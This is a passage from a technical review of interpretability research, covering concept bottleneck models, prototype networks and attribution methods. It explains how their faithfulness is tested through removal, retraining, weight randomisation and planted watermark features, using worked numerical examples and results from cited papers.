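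In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found that on CIFAR-100, layers filled with random numbers did almost as well as layers of the same size with named concepts. Tapli and colleagues had found something similar with random strings. Schmalwasser and colleagues also explain why surprisingly few meaningless concepts may be needed. If a network's 2,048 features vary in only 50 independent ways, 50 random weighted sums of those features can be enough to reconstruct them all.

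They then used a synthetic dataset in which every true concept is known. Each image shows one object, such as a red striped square, and the task is to name its combination of colour, texture and shape. They compared a final layer trained, as usual, on the model's own concept scores with one that applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. The second layer works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

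| Source of the concept labels | Concepts predicted correctly | Learned final layer | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with a quarter wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3%. The learned layer is nearly perfect in every row because it adapts to whatever the scores respond to, so the failures don't show up in its accuracy. The second row shows that random mistakes in the labels do little harm, since they cancel out in training. Consistent mistakes remain, so if a vision-language model applies the label "boat" whenever a picture contains water, the "boat" score becomes a score for water.

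The last row also shows that concept accuracy can be misleading. Grounding DINO, an object detector, often failed to find the concepts at all. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so a model that nearly always predicts "absent" can be right 85% of the time and still be useless. The test was hard for all three labelling models, which learned mainly from natural images but had to label coloured shapes on a white background. They would probably do better on photographs, but a bottleneck's accuracy is not enough to tell whether they do.

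### A benchmark with a missing concept

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a dataset of cartoon robots to test what happens when the list lacks a concept that the task needs. The two types of robot differ in features such as foot shape. There are ten foot designs, five pointy and five flat.

One version of the bottleneck has a single concept for pointy or flat feet. The other has a separate concept for each of the six foot designs in the training images, as might happen if people listed what they saw. The remaining four designs appear only in the test, on 40% of the robots. For these robots, the correct answer to all six foot concepts is "no", so the concepts don't show whether the feet are pointy.

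A black-box network was right on 88% of the robots. The bottleneck with the full concept was right on 84.5%, and on 92.0% after simulated corrections to its concepts. The bottleneck without the full concept was right on 77.6%, and on 85.7% after corrections. With every concept corrected, this second bottleneck was right on 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of the others. So a bottleneck with the right concepts and a person to check them can beat a black box, but checking does not make up for a missing concept.

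Leakage, where information passes around the concepts, didn't make up for it either. Skirzyński and colleagues tried three designs that allow it, and none beat the black box after corrections. One was a concept embedding model, whose internal lists contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet. A classifier could recover the shape 99% of the time when trained on robots with those feet, but only 30% to 90% of the time, depending on the training run, when trained on familiar feet. The model's final layer was also trained on familiar feet, so it made little use of the information.

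The researchers also devised a simple check for leakage that replaces a model's concept scores with its own rounded answers. A score of 0.8 for "square head", for example, becomes a plain "yes". A model that relies only on these answers should lose no accuracy, and the ordinary bottleneck with human-chosen concepts lost none. When CLIP supplied the labels, accuracy fell by 11 points on the robots whose scores were replaced, and by 15 points when the replacements were the true answers. The procedure may cause part of this loss, because it sets each score close to the edge of its usual range.

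In their tests on real images, correcting the concept scores helped bottlenecks trained on human labels and hurt label-free ones. On Derm7pt, a collection of skin lesions with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, correcting all the concepts raised a bottleneck's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free bottleneck fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two corrections per image. On 25 bird species from CUB, in a single training run, full correction raised the bottleneck with human labels from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered the label-free one from 84.8% to 44.5%. The label-free model's higher initial accuracy on the birds depended on scores that don't match the concepts they are named for.

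Standard leakage measures can miss such problems. ECBM, one of the three designs, scored almost zero on a measure of the extra information in its concept scores. It predicts the label directly from the image until someone makes a correction, so that prediction doesn't depend on extra information in the concept scores.

Bottlenecks did much better at checking whether Sudoku boards are valid, a task with a complete list of concepts. Each of 27 concepts states whether one row, column or block is correct, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. The models could leave uncertain boards to a person but had to aim for 99% accuracy on the rest. An ordinary bottleneck labelled 80% of the boards without help, compared with 3% for a black-box network. Both models trained on only 600 boards, and the black box had to learn the entire rule from one yes/no label per board.

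### Prototypes and what people find similar

ProtoPNet matches part of a bird to a prototype only because the lists of numbers that represent them are close together. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether image parts that are close by this measure also look similar to people. They trained three versions of ProtoPNet on CUB, each with a different backbone.

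In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues started with a photograph in which the network correctly matched a stored bird's head to the head in the picture. They then altered some of the pixels to move the match elsewhere, changing each by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. The network now matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with a very high similarity score, and still named the right species. They show examples but don't report how often the method succeeds. Such noise doesn't arise by chance, so the experiment shows that the network can score two image patches as similar when they look different to a person, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

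Their second experiment is more worrying because the problem it revealed could arise by accident. They applied heavy JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves faint traces, to the training pictures of 100 randomly chosen species. For test pictures of those species, the trained networks found strong matches in the compressed versions. In the originals, which look almost the same to a person, similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The networks had learned to use the compression traces as a shortcut, but their explanations still pointed to parts of the bird.

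A hospital could create the same problem by collecting scans of sick patients from one machine and scans of healthy patients from another. Rudin argued that an interpretable model would have exposed the X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable". That may be true, because a person can see a word in the highlighted patch. But the JPEG experiment shows that a prototype network's explanations can fail to reveal a shortcut that has no visible shape.

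The highlighted patch may also not be the one the network used. ProtoPNet draws the patch by enlarging its 7 by 7 grid to cover the photograph. The highlighted area is correct only if each cell depends mainly on the pixels beneath it, but in many backbones a cell can draw on most or all of the picture. A cell over the head may therefore contain information about the tail. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test this. For concept bottlenecks, Saralajew and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, which compared the peak of each concept's map with the marked position of the body part. Most concepts failed that test with all eight backbones.

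A backbone limited to small patches, such as BagNet, makes the highlighted area exact, but the bird audit found that this area can still be the wrong part of the bird.

### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because concept lists for real tasks are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 concepts on CUB, a bottleneck designed to prevent leakage reached 47.6%, while another model with the same concepts and 500 unnamed units reached 73.3%.

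The larger model also responded well to corrections because it was trained with an additional loss, which penalises the model if it gets the species wrong after its concept scores are replaced with their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and the information about each named concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes.

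To test whether the leaky model used its concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five concepts it weighted most for each species with those of the leak-free model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. Two leak-free models from different random starts shared 4.5, while a leaky model without the additional loss shared only 2.0 with the leak-free model.

This is good evidence that the named concepts keep their role. It doesn't show how much of an output they account for, because hundreds of small weights on unnamed units can add up to more than five large ones. Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts raise the same doubt. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that no model can fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list of concepts. This reply seems to confuse making accurate predictions with fully explaining them. A strict bottleneck with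 22 concepts often gets the bird wrong, but its concept scores account for everything its final layer did.

### What the remedies cost

Rounding the concept scores is the easiest remedy. It lowered the accuracy of the ordinary bottleneck in the bird audit by 0.6 to 5 points, and that of the concept embedding model by 13 points when each photograph had its own labels. The audit also showed that rounded scores can still encode the species.

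Independent training fits the final layer to the true concepts, so the layer does not come to rely on quirks in the predicted scores. In Koh and colleagues' experiments on birds, training the two parts separately lowered accuracy by about four points. The 47.6% with 22 concepts suggests that the drop can be much larger when the list is short, though the model that scored 73.3% also had a different architecture. Other researchers add a penalty for leakage to the training loss, but neither the bird audit nor Espinosa Zarlenga's paper reports how much this lowers accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training prototype networks on altered images made their similarity scores more robust but lowered their accuracy.

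On CUB, the reported parity in accuracy mostly disappears under the strictest remedy. A bottleneck that computes its scores from small patches and learns only from concept labels identifies 43% of the birds, compared with 82.5% for Koh and colleagues' standard network. The two experiments differ in several ways, and better labels would probably raise the lower figure, but a gap of nearly 40 points is too large for differences in experimental detail to explain.

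AnyBottle's results hold up better, since on ordinary photographs it stayed close to its teacher even when its features could only be present or absent. It is still unclear whether the name an automated agent gave each feature describes everything the feature responds to, a test the bird classifiers failed.

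## Faithfulness tests by removal and randomisation

An attribution map that highlights a bird's head may not show what an opaque network used, so attributions raise the same doubt as the concept scores of a bottleneck. Researchers mainly test attributions by removing the highest-scoring parts of the input and checking whether the output changes, or by scrambling the network's weights and checking whether the attribution changes. Both tests can mislead, and some remedies replace the model that the explanation was supposed to describe.

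### How attribution methods work

The gradient method scores each pixel by how fast the output changes as that pixel changes:

attribution of pixel i = ∂f / ∂xᵢ,

where f is the model's score for a label. A single backward pass through the network gives the values for all pixels, but they describe only tiny changes. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as some input rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1 however large the input becomes. When the input is 2, its gradient is 0, even though setting the input to 0 would bring the output down to 0.

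Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b, often a black image, to the real input x:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient along the line.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals the difference in output between the baseline and the input.

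Occlusion removes one part of the input, runs the model again and records how far the score falls, so it needs no gradients. On text, researchers call this leave-one-out. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and a model gives it a 0.95 probability of being positive. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability to 0.93, and deleting "wonderful" lowers it to 0.94, so the two words get scores of 0.02 and 0.01. Deleting both lowers it to 0.55. Occlusion makes both words look unimportant because the model needs only one of them to give a high probability.

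SHAP averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. Adding "superb" first raises the probability from 0.55 to 0.94, and adding it after "wonderful" raises the probability from 0.93 to 0.95. The average of these two effects, 0.39 and 0.02, is 0.205. The same calculation gives "wonderful" 0.195, and the two scores add up to 0.40, the full effect of the pair. A 30-word review has over a billion subsets of words, so in practice SHAP software estimates this average.

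Occlusion correctly measures the effect of deleting one word, while SHAP divides the credit between the two words. A reader who sees only "superb: 0.205" could easily mistake this SHAP value for the effect of deleting "superb", which is ten times smaller.

### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Three common measures use removal to score an explanation. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label, and φ the list of attributions. A perturbation I is a change to the input, such as deleting certain words. Then

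infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²,

where φ · I is the change that the attributions predict, and the part in square brackets is the change that occurs. Lower is better.

The other two apply to a rationale R, such as a few selected words:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone),
comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R).

A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the selected words alone preserve the output, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the output drops sharply when those words are removed.

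Suppose the rationale for the review is "superb". If keeping only that word gives a probability of 0.92, sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03, which is very good. Removing it gives 0.93, so comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, which is very bad. Both results are correct, because the word is enough for a positive verdict but isn't necessary while "wonderful" is still there.

Infidelity depends heavily on the choice of perturbations. Deleting one of the two words at a time gives occlusion an infidelity of 0 and SHAP about 0.034. If both words are deleted together, occlusion predicts a fall of 0.03, but the actual fall is 0.40. Its infidelity is then about 0.137, while SHAP's is 0.

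### A proof that the measures conflict

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They construct a model with four features, each present or absent, that gives the full input a score of 20. Dividing all the scores by 20 turns them into probabilities. They compare three attributions, taking the two highest-scoring features of each as its rationale, and compute infidelity by removing one feature at a time.

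| Explanation | Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each measure. Explanation A lists exactly how far the score falls when each feature alone is missing, so its infidelity is zero, but it does worst on the other two measures. Removing only feature 3 lowers the score by 2 points and removing only feature 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19 because they are largely redundant, like "superb" and "wonderful". The model's behaviour is also reasonable, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

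The proof shows that such reversals can happen but doesn't establish how often they do. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) illustrate the same problem with an image classifier, where two removal measures give conflicting results for explanations from four methods. They try to avoid this problem by proving that one attribution can be the best on ten measures at once. Their proof assumes there is a single attribution method whose scores track the effects of removal as closely as any scores could, for every input and every collection of removals.

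Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model violates this assumption, though neither paper makes the comparison. Feature 1 must score higher than feature 3, and feature 2 higher than feature 4, because removing feature 1 alone does more damage than removing feature 3 alone, and likewise for features 2 and 4. Features 1 and 2 must therefore have a higher total than features 3 and 4. But removing 3 and 4 together causes a 19-point drop, while removing 1 and 2 together causes only a 14-point drop, which would require 3 and 4 to have the higher total, so no set of four scores can meet both requirements.

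According to Shanklin and colleagues, anyone who designs such a test must make three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to run, such as the review without "superb" or with nothing else.
- **Assessment:** what counts as a good result for each comparison, such as a large fall in the score, a small one, or one that matches a prediction.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the results, for example as an average or a correlation.

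They show that eight existing measures differ only in these choices. In their view, the general demand for faithfulness leaves open what an explanation means. Highlighting "superb" could mean that the word was enough for the verdict or that the verdict depended on it, and only the first is true. So someone has to decide what the explanation is for before choosing a test.

Their main case is the notice American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which states the principal reasons. In an invented example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A SHAP-like method splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either of the other two factors would lower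 the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the notice is meant to help applicants find errors in their records, it lists the wrong reasons.

### Why removal produces strange inputs

All these measures run the model on inputs with something missing. Such inputs are usually out of distribution, and the output may change for that reason alone.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect is. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to name the objects was therefore still in the pictures, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained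 on pictures like them.

A test that only deletes pixels can therefore make a worthless attribution look good. Hooker and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, as if the ranking had been right.

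Text has the same problem. A masked language model such as RoBERTa learns to fill in blanks, but usually with only 12% or 15% of the words blanked out. Further training on a particular task can then make it worse at handling blanks. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) blanked out every word and compared RoBERTa models trained in the ordinary way with the rule of always choosing the most common label. The models did worse than the rule, although they should have matched it with no words left to read.

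### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute an attribution for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate than one trained on images with randomly chosen pixels removed, the highest-scoring pixels matter. They tested this on photographs of objects, birds and food, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each setting.

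Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) all did worse than random choice at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge filter, which does not use the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these attributions, and VarGrad takes their variance. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages them without squaring, was no better than random.

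The researchers also tried keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest, which resembles a sufficiency test. All the methods then scored about the same, so this version hardly separates good attributions from bad ones on photographs.

Later results with ROAR were mixed. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels that integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or a version of SHAP ranked highest had no effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Four other methods found pixels that mattered, but blurring the attribution maps of one of them improved its score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. This is probably because removing the pixels ranked highest by a blurry map erases a whole region, while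 doing the same with a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels from which a new network can work out the missing ones. ROAR might therefore favour a blurry map over a sharper one that describes the original network better.

A more basic objection is that ROAR trains a new network with the same architecture, and this network may solve the task differently from the original. Suppose a classifier relies on "superb" and ignores "wonderful", and the two words usually appear together. If "superb" is deleted from every review, a new classifier can learn to use "wonderful" and be just as accurate. "Superb" would then appear unimportant under ROAR, although the original classifier depended on it. Hooker and colleagues accept that redundancy can hide an important feature until all its substitutes are removed, but argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the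 original network too.

Madsen and colleagues add that retraining leaks the correct label, because the attribution determines which words are removed and the new model can pick up clues from the pattern of gaps. ROAR indicates how much of a dataset's information an attribution method finds on average, but it's a poor way to check the explanation of a particular output from a hospital's own network.

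### Training the model on masked inputs

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid retraining by preparing the model for missing words in advance. When they train RoBERTa on a task such as classifying reviews, they leave half of the texts in each batch intact. For each of the other texts, they draw a percentage between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the words at random. On 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on complete texts, though training took roughly twice as long. On two synthetic datasets, training the larger version of RoBERTa failed in up to three out of five runs.

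They then use a statistical test to check whether the masked texts are out of distribution for the model. The test compares the model's internal activations on these texts with those on validation texts masked at random. The masked texts were often out of distribution after ordinary training, but almost never after masked training.

To score an attribution method, the researchers mask the 10% of words it ranks highest, recompute the attributions for the remaining words, mask another 10%, and repeat until none are left. Recomputing accounts for redundant words. For example, "wonderful" moves up the ranking once "superb" is masked. The score is the area between two accuracy curves, one for masking at random and one for masking by attribution, and it is negative when the method does worse than random. The table shows some results for SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and bAbI-2,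 a synthetic set of questions about short stories.

| Method | Signed? | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | yes | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Leave-one-out | yes | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out | no | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients | no | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Gradient | no | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input | yes | −3.7 | 19.7 |

A signed method separates the words that favour the label from those that count against it. Masking only the favourable words can make the model predict the opposite label. This gives signed methods an advantage, so it is only fair to compare them with other signed methods. Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are consistently the most faithful. This is clearly true for film reviews, but on bAbI-2, integrated gradients and leave-one-out are practically tied.

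Beam search scores highest because it searches directly for the order of masking that most damages the model's output. This is legitimate for finding which words the output depended on. But because the search optimises the score, the score is no longer independent evidence for the explanation. It also gives little information about sufficiency.

Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the model that will be used, but that model must be trained on masked inputs. A hospital with an existing network would have to train it further, and the resulting model might rely on different evidence. Masked training may also encourage the redundancy that makes single-word explanations misleading, since often removing "superb" from reviews favours learning "wonderful" as well. Madsen and colleagues do not test this. They also cannot show directly that masked training makes attributions more faithful, because their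 measure is invalid for a model trained without masks. Their indirect evidence is a comparison with an improved version of ROAR, where the gradient method's relative score on SST-2 was 26 instead of 40, but the two figures come from different models and procedures.

### Agreement and validity

Guide Labs, the maker of Steerling-8B, turned these lessons into a definition. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs call an attribution faithful, for a given model and a given set of interventions, if it meets two conditions. Agreement means that the attribution predicts what an intervention will do:

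|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. Validity means that the model's training included the altered inputs that the intervention produces, such as texts with blanks.

With a tolerance of 0.05 in the review example, SHAP's score of 0.205 for "superb" fails agreement when that word is deleted, because the real fall is 0.02. The occlusion scores pass when either word is deleted alone but fail when both are deleted, because they predict a fall of 0.03 and the real fall is 0.40. If the classifier has never seen a text with gaps, all these comparisons also fail validity, and the fall of 0.40 may be partly due to the text being unusual.

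The usual methods therefore fail for different reasons. Gradients tend to violate agreement because they measure the effect of an infinitesimal change to a word, while a person usually cares about the effect of removing it. Occlusion and SHAP tend to violate validity because they fill the gap with values unlike the model's training data. Guide Labs instead trains the model on blanks from the beginning and defines a word's attribution as the change in the output when a blank replaces it. This gives validity without a separate round of training, but the method cannot explain a model already trained in the ordinary way.

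The definition is clearer than most, largely because anyone who claims faithfulness must state the interventions and the tolerance. However, agreement tests an attribution only on interventions that were not used to compute it. A score obtained by blanking out one word is bound to match the effect of blanking out that word. It is more informative to test whether such scores also predict the effect of removing a phrase or a whole sentence, and the "superb" and "wonderful" example shows how they can fail to do so.

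### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing saliency maps by randomising the network's weights and leaving the input intact. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights do. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights from (3, 1) to (1, 3) reverses which input matters more.

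One test resets a trained network's weights to random values and compares the new saliency map with the original. One version randomises the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, while another randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact. A related test compares the maps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which cannot have learned anything useful about the task.

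Many maps barely changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as examples of methods that did not depend on the weights or the training data. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed. For a picture of a handwritten zero, most methods neatly outlined the digit even when the network had learned from random labels and could only guess, so the maps would have convinced anyone who judged them by eye.

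Later work has made these failures harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task distorts the result. A picture of a single digit contains little else, so a map from almost any network may outline the digit. In a modified test, each picture contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation now both passed, because their maps highlighted the relevant object for a trained network but not for a random one. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that the original tests ignored the sign of each attribution, and that a method can fail for reasons other than insensitivity to the weights. Neither paper disputes that an explanation should depend on the model.

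Passing the test shows that an explanation depends on the network, but not that it finds the pixels the network relies on. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and painted the resulting noise over the picture would pass. The gradient method passed the modified version of this test but did worse than random in ROAR.

Some recent methods do pass. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) introduces WAM, which attributes an output to wavelets (patterns at different scales) instead of single pixels. As the researchers scrambled more layers of an ImageNet network, WAM's maps correlated significantly less with the originals. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result for HiT, an image transformer designed to have readable patch-level maps, and takes it as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees." That claim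 goes too far, because the result shows only that the maps depend on HiT's weights, and maps of the wrong regions could depend on them too. In both cases, the method's designers ran the test themselves.

Guo and colleagues' own method, DeepFaith, trains a second network to produce attributions, using the best-scoring explanations from existing methods and the measured effects of removal. They report that it achieved the highest overall score on their ten removal measures across 12 tasks with images, text and tables. But they trained the second network on the same kind of removal effects that these measures record. Once trained, the network also produces attributions without using the model it explains. Randomising that model's weights would therefore leave DeepFaith's attributions unchanged until it was retrained. An organisation that updates its classifier every month would have to retrain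 the explainer each time too.

### What some attributions cannot reveal

Even a perfectly computed attribution may be unable to answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties that their designers usually present as strengths. An attribution method is complete if

sum of the attributions = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

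An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the same attribution as it would if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

Together, the two properties determine the attribution for any model that sums a separate function of each feature. Each feature's attribution is its function's value at the current input minus that function's average over the baseline, regardless of how the function behaves near that input.

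Suppose a chest X-ray model's output includes a term that depends on the brightness of a printed marker. The term is 0 for a black marker, which is the baseline, and 0.4 at this scan's brightness of 0.8. Between brightness 0.7 and 0.9, the term stays at 0.4 in model A but rises steeply in model B. Integrated gradients attributes 0.4 to the marker in both models, so a radiologist can't use it to tell whether a slightly brighter marker would change the prediction. If the term were also 0 at brightness 0.8, the attribution would be 0, even if small changes in brightness around 0.8 changed the output sharply.

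Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a statistical test. The user sees only the attribution and must decide between two hypotheses, such as whether the model is sensitive to the marker or not. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "sensitive" at random 30% of the time will be right about 30% of sensitive models and 70% of insensitive ones, and the two rates add up to 100% for any such guess. Since A and B have the same attribution, any rule based on it must treat them alike, so it can't guarantee rates that add up to more than 100% across all the models in question.

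The theorem applies to classes of models rich enough to contain such pairs, including ordinary neural networks, when the baseline is some distance from the input. It doesn't apply to linear models, which behave the same way near every input. It describes the worst case, which trained networks might not reach. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that these methods can fail on average, both in a theoretical analysis of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images.

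The result is narrower than its title suggests. Integrated gradients correctly predicts that blacking out the marker completely would lower the scores of models A and B by 0.4. It fails for small changes, where the plain gradient is more reliable. When features interact, attributions become unreliable even for complete removal, as SHAP's 0.205 for "superb" shows.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also proves that standard attributions, which score features individually, fail even for very simple functions that contain one group of correlated features. It shows that scoring whole groups of features can succeed in these cases. "Superb" and "wonderful" would then share one score of 0.40, exactly the effect of deleting both words.

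In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) judge an explanation by what a user learns from it. Someone who sees a model's output for one input can rule out every model that would have given a different output. An explanation is informative if it narrows the remaining models to a measurably less complex class. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a smooth function, because the function could still behave in any way a short distance from the input. SHAP values are also uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

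Günther and colleagues also identify conditions under which explanations become informative. Gradients are informative if the developer guarantees that the model's output changes slowly and smoothly, and SHAP values are informative if the trees are shallow. Alternatively, the developer can guarantee that the explanation holds for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Their setting is tabular data, but they see a link to images, because networks trained to resist small malicious changes often have more readable gradients. They conjecture informally that a model with useful explanations for all its outputs must already be simple. If they are right, this supports Rudin's side of the dispute, because a black box would need many of the restrictions that its defenders hoped to avoid. But the conjecture concerns explanations for every input from a model about which the user knows almost nothing else,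 and a hospital may only need to answer one question about one network.

For such cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times. To find out whether a network relies on the word "portable", researchers could cover the word on a thousand X-rays, replace it with another word, and paste it onto scans that lack it. The results are less reliable the more the altered scans differ from the network's training data, so researchers would still need to train the network on masked images or make very realistic edits. The method also works better for testing a few suspected features than for searching for unknown ones. Checking one printed word takes a few thousand runs, whereas a 224-by-224-pixel photograph has over a billion pairs of pixels that could be tested.

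## Faithfulness tests with a planted answer

Removal tests can't check an attribution against the truth, because nobody knows in advance which parts of a photograph or review a trained network relies on. Some researchers therefore alter the training data so that the model has to rely on a known feature, such as a watermark. They confirm that it does, and then check whether the explanation points to that feature.

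### Forcing a network to use a watermark

If a test adds a watermark to every photograph of one bird species, a network could still tell the species apart by their beaks. A map that highlighted the beaks would then be correct, but the test would count it as a failure. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier test with pictures of dogs and birds on different backgrounds. A network could reach high accuracy on those pictures from the animals alone, though the test's designers assumed that it relied on the background. Zhou and colleagues raise a similar objection to Yang's *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), which had found that some methods tend to give unimportant features too much credit.

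Their own method first makes the birds less useful for predicting the label. It keeps each label with probability r, flips it otherwise, and then adds the watermark to match the new label. For a network that ignores the watermark,

highest expected accuracy = the larger of r and 1 − r.

If r is 0.5, a network that doesn't use the watermark can do no better than chance. A network that gets 190 of 200 test photographs right must be using the watermark, because the probability of doing that well by chance is practically zero. A network may also rely on the absence of a watermark, so the researchers count attribution to the empty corner as correct.

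The researchers trained 100 networks, each on two similar species and one of five artefacts: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy passed 95% accuracy. The researchers then measured how much of each saliency map's attribution fell inside the altered region. These regions covered 40% of the picture on average, so random noise would have put about 40% there, and a correct map nearly 100%. SHAP did best of the five methods, with an average of 69%. The gradient method, SmoothGrad, LIME and Grad-CAM (which weights the network's internal feature maps by their gradients) did worse, and no method was reliable across all the artefacts.

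When r is above 0.5, the birds become partly useful again, and the watermark's fair share of the credit can be calculated. Suppose r is 0.7 and the network is always right. It would score 50% with no information, at most 70% from the birds alone, and 100% from the watermark alone. Adding the watermark first gains 50 points, and adding it after the birds gains at least 30, for an average of at least 40. Adding the birds first gains at most 20 points, and adding them after the watermark gains none, for an average of at most 10. The watermark should therefore get at least 80% of the credit. SHAP is meant to estimate such shares, and its attribution to watermarks did fall as r rose, but its attribution to the other four artefacts showed no such trend.

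### Synthetic birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) drew the birds in *FunnyBirds* on a computer. Each of the 50 species has a different combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and the researchers can redraw any picture with a part missing. They randomly removed parts from half of the 50,000 training pictures, so a bird without a beak is not out of distribution.

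They measured how important each part is to a network by removing the part and recording how far the score for the species fell. They then ranked the five parts by importance and compared this ranking with the explanation's. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed. The overall score in the table, from 0 to 1, also covers whether the explanation finds enough parts to identify the species and whether it changes sensibly when the user asks about another species. The table shows 11 of the 24 combinations of network and explanation.

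| Network | Explanation | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 99% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| VGG16 | Integrated gradients | 99% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 100% | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 100% | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Grad-CAM | 98% | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Integrated gradients | 98% | 0.30 | 0.82 |
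| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | RISE (random masking) | 98% | 0.58 | 0.77 |
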